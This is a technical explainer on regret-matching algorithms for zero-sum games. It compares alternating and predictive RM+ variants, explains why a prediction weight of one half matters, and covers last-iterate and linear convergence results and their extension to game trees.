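The theorem behind this comparison assumes that alternating RM+ keeps player 2's probabilities a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the predictive version is at least a fixed distance from alternating RM+ each time it plays pure strategies, though it may eventually stop playing them. In runs of 200,000 iterations, the assumption held and the predictive version kept jumping to pure strategies for all 60 values of $a$, but Li and Huang do not prove that either continues in longer runs.

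On the 47 matrix games, the gain from each update accounted for a median of about 40 per cent of the speedup, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from smaller regrets, which have no theoretical explanation. Between 20,000 and 200,000 iterations, the gap of alternating RM+ typically shrank like $T^{-0.82}$. It is not known whether alternating RM+ has a $1/T$ guarantee.

The results also depend on the game. Predictive RM+ with simultaneous updates beat alternating RM+ by a factor of 14 in Kuhn poker, but similar methods were 19 to 70 times worse in Leduc poker. On the matrix games, combining prediction and alternation beat the better result from either one alone by a factor of about three.

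### Counting each strategy twice

Under alternation each payoff vector $u^t$ meets two strategies of the same player, $x^t$ before the update and $x^{t+1}$ after it. Alternating regret counts both:

$$R_{\mathrm{alt}}^T = \max_x \sum_{t=1}^T \langle u^t,\, 2x - x^t - x^{t+1}\rangle = 2R^T - \sum_{t=1}^T \langle u^t, x^{t+1} - x^t\rangle.$$

The two players' alternating regrets add up to $2T$ times the gap, to within Δ. In the up-and-left example, each player's alternating regret is $T/2$, so this measure detects the mistake that ordinary regret misses.

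Alternating regret can stay small even against an arbitrary opponent. For example, Hedge with $n$ actions and a small step η has ordinary regret of at most about $\ln n/\eta$ plus η/2 times the sum, over all rounds, of the payoff variance under the player's own strategy. Each update gains about η times that round's variance. In the formula above, the variance terms therefore cancel to leading order, leaving mostly the fixed term $2\ln n/\eta$.

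Li and Huang cite two results on alternating regret. Tao and Zheng (2026) designed a variant of Hedge whose alternating regret stays of order $\log n$, proved a matching lower bound, and obtained a gap of order $\log n/T$ for the average strategies. Hait and colleagues (2025) proved that predictive RM+ and optimistic gradient methods can have alternating regret of order $\sqrt T$. A $1/T$ guarantee for predictive regret matching therefore has to use the fact that the opponent is also learning.

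Nguyen and colleagues do this with an alternating version of the variation bound:

$$R_{\mathrm{alt}}^T \le \alpha + \beta \sum_{t=2}^T \|u^t - u^{t-1}\|^2 - \gamma \sum_{t=1}^T \|x^{t+1} - x^t\|^2.$$

The constants may depend on the sequence of payoffs but not on $T$. As with simultaneous updates, one player's payoffs change only when the other player changes strategy. If γ is large enough compared with β, the movement terms outweigh the payoff changes, and the gap of the plain averages is at most a constant divided by $T$.

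### Why half a prediction

Predictive RM+ adds the last regret vector to the totals before choosing a strategy. Nguyen and colleagues study a family of algorithms that add λ times this vector, where λ = 0 gives RM+ and λ = 1 gives predictive RM+. They prove that λ = 1/2 is the only fixed weight for which the alternating variation bound holds on every bounded sequence of payoffs.

A short calculation shows what is special about one half. Let $Q$ be the current totals, $r$ the last regret vector and $r'$ the next one. As long as no entry falls below zero, the player plays in proportion to $Q + \lambda r$, and $r'$ is at right angles to that vector. The squared length of the totals therefore changes by

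$$\|Q + r'\|^2 - \|Q\|^2 = \lambda\|r' - r\|^2 + (1-\lambda)\|r'\|^2 - \lambda\|r\|^2.$$

Over many rounds, the last two terms add up to about $(1 - 2\lambda)$ times the sum of all squared regrets. If $\lambda$ is below one half, the totals keep growing even when the regrets barely change. If it is above one half, steady regrets make the totals shrink, which raises the effective step size and can make the strategies unstable. At one half, the two terms roughly cancel, and lasting growth comes only from changes in the regrets.

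For example, suppose the totals are 6 and 4 and the last regrets are −1 and 1. With half prediction, the player mixes the two actions in the ratio 5.5 to 4.5. If the second action then pays 1 more than the first, the regrets are −0.45 and 0.55, and the squared length of the totals falls from 52 to 51.5. But the squared length minus half the squared length of the latest change in the totals rises from 51 to 51.25. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this corrected value never falls, even when RM+ resets negative totals to zero, and use it in place of the length.

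Their counterexamples for other weights use the same imbalance. For λ above one half, the payoffs and totals shrink by the same factor in each block of rounds. The strategies depend only on proportions, so they repeat the same cycle forever, while the payoff changes add up to a finite amount. For λ below one half, the alternating regret grows like $\sqrt T$ although the squared payoff changes add up to only about $\log T$. With λ = 1/3, a weight from an earlier algorithm called SAPCFR+, this construction needs at least 26 actions.

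The failure of the bound does not prove that other weights converge slowly in self-play, but numerical evidence suggests that some do. Nguyen and colleagues used a search to find a game with 177,702 actions per player in which the average gap for λ = 1/3 shrank like $1/\sqrt T$ and the latest strategies were still oscillating after a billion iterations. Half prediction converged on the same game. No general convergence guarantee is known, even for tables, for full prediction with alternating updates, which PCFR+ combines.

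### Six solvers on fifteen games

Nguyen and colleagues then used half prediction at every information set of 15 games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, liar's dice, Battleship and three no-limit hold'em subgames. They compared six versions of CFR, all with alternating updates and the same averaging rules. For each game they recorded the time and iterations needed to bring half the duality gap below $10^{-3}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$, using the better of the last strategy and an average heavily weighted towards late rounds. At least three algorithms reached the target in 33 cases. The table shows how often each came first or among the first three, counting ties.

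| Local learner | First, by iterations | First, by time | Top three, by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half prediction | 10 | 14 | 30 |
| One-third prediction (SAPCFR+) | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| Full prediction (PCFR+) | 3 | 5 | 21 |
| Full prediction with discounting | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Length-preserving rule (IR-PRM+) | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Discounting without prediction | 6 | 5 | 8 |

Half prediction needed fewer iterations than full prediction in 20 cases and more in 6. The largest difference was in a pursuit game, where full prediction needed 66 times as many iterations to reach $10^{-6}$. In Battleship, half prediction needed 1.7 to 2.8 times as many iterations as full prediction. Discounting without prediction was still the fastest on the hold'em subgames.

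These results support a smaller prediction weight more clearly than they support a weight of exactly one half. Measured by iterations, a weight of one third came first as often as one half, although its local learner does not satisfy the alternating variation bound. The theorems for a weight of one half cover only games in table form, whereas all 15 test games are trees.

### Why the last strategy can go in circles

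A program that can use its latest strategy does not need a second table to store the average strategy. If it uses neural networks, it also avoids training another network to represent the average, which would introduce further errors. The classical theorems do not justify using the latest strategy, because it may cycle.

In a game where each player has two actions and both mix at equilibrium, let $p$ and $q$ be the differences between the two players' probabilities and their equilibrium values. In the simplest model, each player takes gradient steps of size $\eta$. Player 1 moves by $\eta q$ and player 2 by $-\eta p$, so each step moves the point $(p, q)$ at right angles to the line joining it to the equilibrium.

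With simultaneous updates, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$. For $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows by 64 per cent in 100 rounds. With alternating updates, player 2 uses the new value of $p$, and the quantity $p^2 + q^2 + \eta pq$ stays constant, so the pair circles the equilibrium on an ellipse. The average of the points on the ellipse is close to its centre, so the average strategy can converge even though the last strategy never does.

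Prediction pulls the pair of strategies toward equilibrium. For small η and a prediction weight of λ, their distance from equilibrium changes each round by a fraction of about $(1/2 - \lambda)\eta^2$ under simultaneous updates and $-\lambda\eta^2$ under alternating updates. In this model, a prediction weight of 1/2 is just too small to bring simultaneous learners to equilibrium, but it is enough for alternating learners.

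Nguyen and colleagues prove such a separation for RM+ with half prediction. Their game is rock–paper–scissors, where a win is worth one unit, with a fourth action that loses four units to rock, loses three to paper or scissors, and ties with itself. Without the fourth action, both learners would start at the equilibrium and stay there. After one round of uniform play over all four actions, the regrets for the first three are 1, 0.75 and 0.75, so simultaneous learners both move to the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. They never play the fourth action again, but their strategies keep circling, and in the long run the gap stays at or above $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$. With alternating updates, the same learners converge to one third on each of the first three actions.

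The last strategy converges in every zero-sum table under alternating half prediction, and also under the length-preserving rule IR-PRM+. The proof adds a term to the variation bound to control the gap of each round, and shows that the squared gaps of all rounds have a finite sum $C$. The gap of the latest pair therefore tends to zero, and the best pair among the first $T$ has a gap of at most $\sqrt{C/T}$. A further argument rules out slow drift along the set of equilibria, so the strategies converge to a single equilibrium even if the game has many.

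### Linear convergence and its price

In many games, the last strategies of the length-preserving methods converge linearly, which is faster than the bound $\sqrt{C/T}$ guarantees. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round, so each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes the same number of rounds.

In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, Li and Huang (September 2026) explain why the last strategy converges linearly under IREG-PRM+, the version with simultaneous updates and an extra payoff vector for the prediction. The length of the vector of regret totals never falls, and they prove that it rises to a finite limit in every matrix game. The inverse of this length acts as the step size, so the step size also converges. Near a unique equilibrium, after one round the players use only the actions that the equilibrium uses. From then on the update is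 smooth and behaves almost like multiplication by a fixed matrix, whose eigenvalues determine the rate of convergence.

IREG-PRM+ converges linearly if a number $s$ is below 1. This number is the limiting step size multiplied by the largest singular value of the payoff matrix, after removing the actions that the equilibrium does not use and subtracting the value of the game. The step size is inversely proportional to the payoffs, so $s$ does not depend on the units of the payoffs.

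In their November paper, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, Li and Huang (2026) study IR-PRM+, which uses the last payoff vector as its prediction. The table compares the methods, and its last column gives the number of rounds per additional decimal digit of accuracy if $s = 0.1$ and all non-zero singular values are equal.

| Algorithm | Payoff vectors per player per round | Linear if $s$ is below | Rounds per digit |
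|---|---|---|---|
| IREG-PRM+, simultaneous | 2 | 1 | 463 |
| IR-PRM+, simultaneous | 1 | $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$ | 454 |
| IR-PRM+, alternating | 1 | 2/3 | 229 |

Alternation roughly halves the number of rounds when $s$ is small. For IR-PRM+, the error falls by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$ per round, whatever the value of $s$.

Runs that started from zero ended below their thresholds in all 184 cases with a measurable limit in the September tests, which covered 216 random games, and in all 163 games with a unique mixed equilibrium in the November tests. For IREG-PRM+, Li and Huang constructed games in which a perfectly symmetric run converges, in exact arithmetic, to a limit above the threshold. In practice, rounding errors pushed the runs away from that limit, and they ended below the threshold. For IR-PRM+, the November paper does not settle whether every run from zero ends below the threshold.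 Almost every random payoff matrix has a unique equilibrium, but structured games often have more than one, and Kuhn poker has a family of them.

The payoff range affects the speed of convergence through the limiting step size. Multiplying the payoffs involving the fourth action in the game above by 1,000 raises Δ from 8 to 8,000. The first-round regrets under simultaneous IR-PRM+ become 1,000, 750 and 750 for both players, and the totals have a length of 1,458. In this game $s$ equals one divided by the final length when the two players' lengths agree, as they do here by symmetry. It can therefore be at most 1/1,458, and each additional digit takes at least about 9.8 million rounds. The rate is still linear, but the number of rounds per digit grows with the square of Δ, because the first-round regrets permanently limit the step size.

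### From tables to game trees

Nguyen and colleagues' convergence theorems and both linear rates apply only to games in table form. Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, prove convergence for game trees as well. Their paper, which appeared at about the same time, also settles whether the length-preserving rule keeps its guarantees when it predicts with the last round's payoffs.

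The difficulty is that such a prediction is wrong by an amount that depends on the opponent's full movement since the last round, while the earlier regret bound controls only the part of the movement that the prediction itself causes. Sullins and Kash bound the rest by the growth of the totals. If $\rho^t$ is the length of the totals before round $t$, $x^t$ the strategy played and $\tilde x^{t+1}$ the strategy in proportion to the updated totals, then with $n$ actions

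$$\|\tilde x^{t+1} - x^t\|^2 \le 2(1+\sqrt n)^2\,\frac{\rho^{t+1} - \rho^t}{\rho^{t+1}}.$$

Thus, when a player's vector of regret totals is long, the player's strategy changes less, which makes the opponent's predictions more accurate and slows the growth of the opponent's totals. Since this holds for both players, both vectors stay bounded in length.

The same argument works with one learner per information set, whether updates are simultaneous or alternating. In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the average strategies converge at the rate $1/T$, the gap of the latest strategies tends to zero, and the best pair so far has a gap of order $1/\sqrt T$. Like Zhang and colleagues' result, the theorem needs a full-reach equilibrium, which large poker games probably lack. It also gives no linear rate. Li and Huang found only indirect evidence of similar behaviour in trees. In Kuhn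 and Leduc poker, the growth of the totals in each round tracked the gap closely enough that it could be used to monitor progress with far fewer best-response calculations.

Optimistic gradient methods with a fixed step size converge linearly in extensive-form games, according to a 2021 result by Lee and colleagues that Li and Huang cite, but the user has to choose the step size. Another method, reward transformation, adds a penalty to the payoffs for moving away from a reference strategy, solves the modified game, and then moves the reference to the solution. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to CFR and reports a proof that the last strategy converges in extensive-form games, but gives no rate. Earlier versions with a fixed, hand-tuned penalty weight often converged slowly or oscillated.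 Ren and colleagues adjust the weight and the reference during the run.
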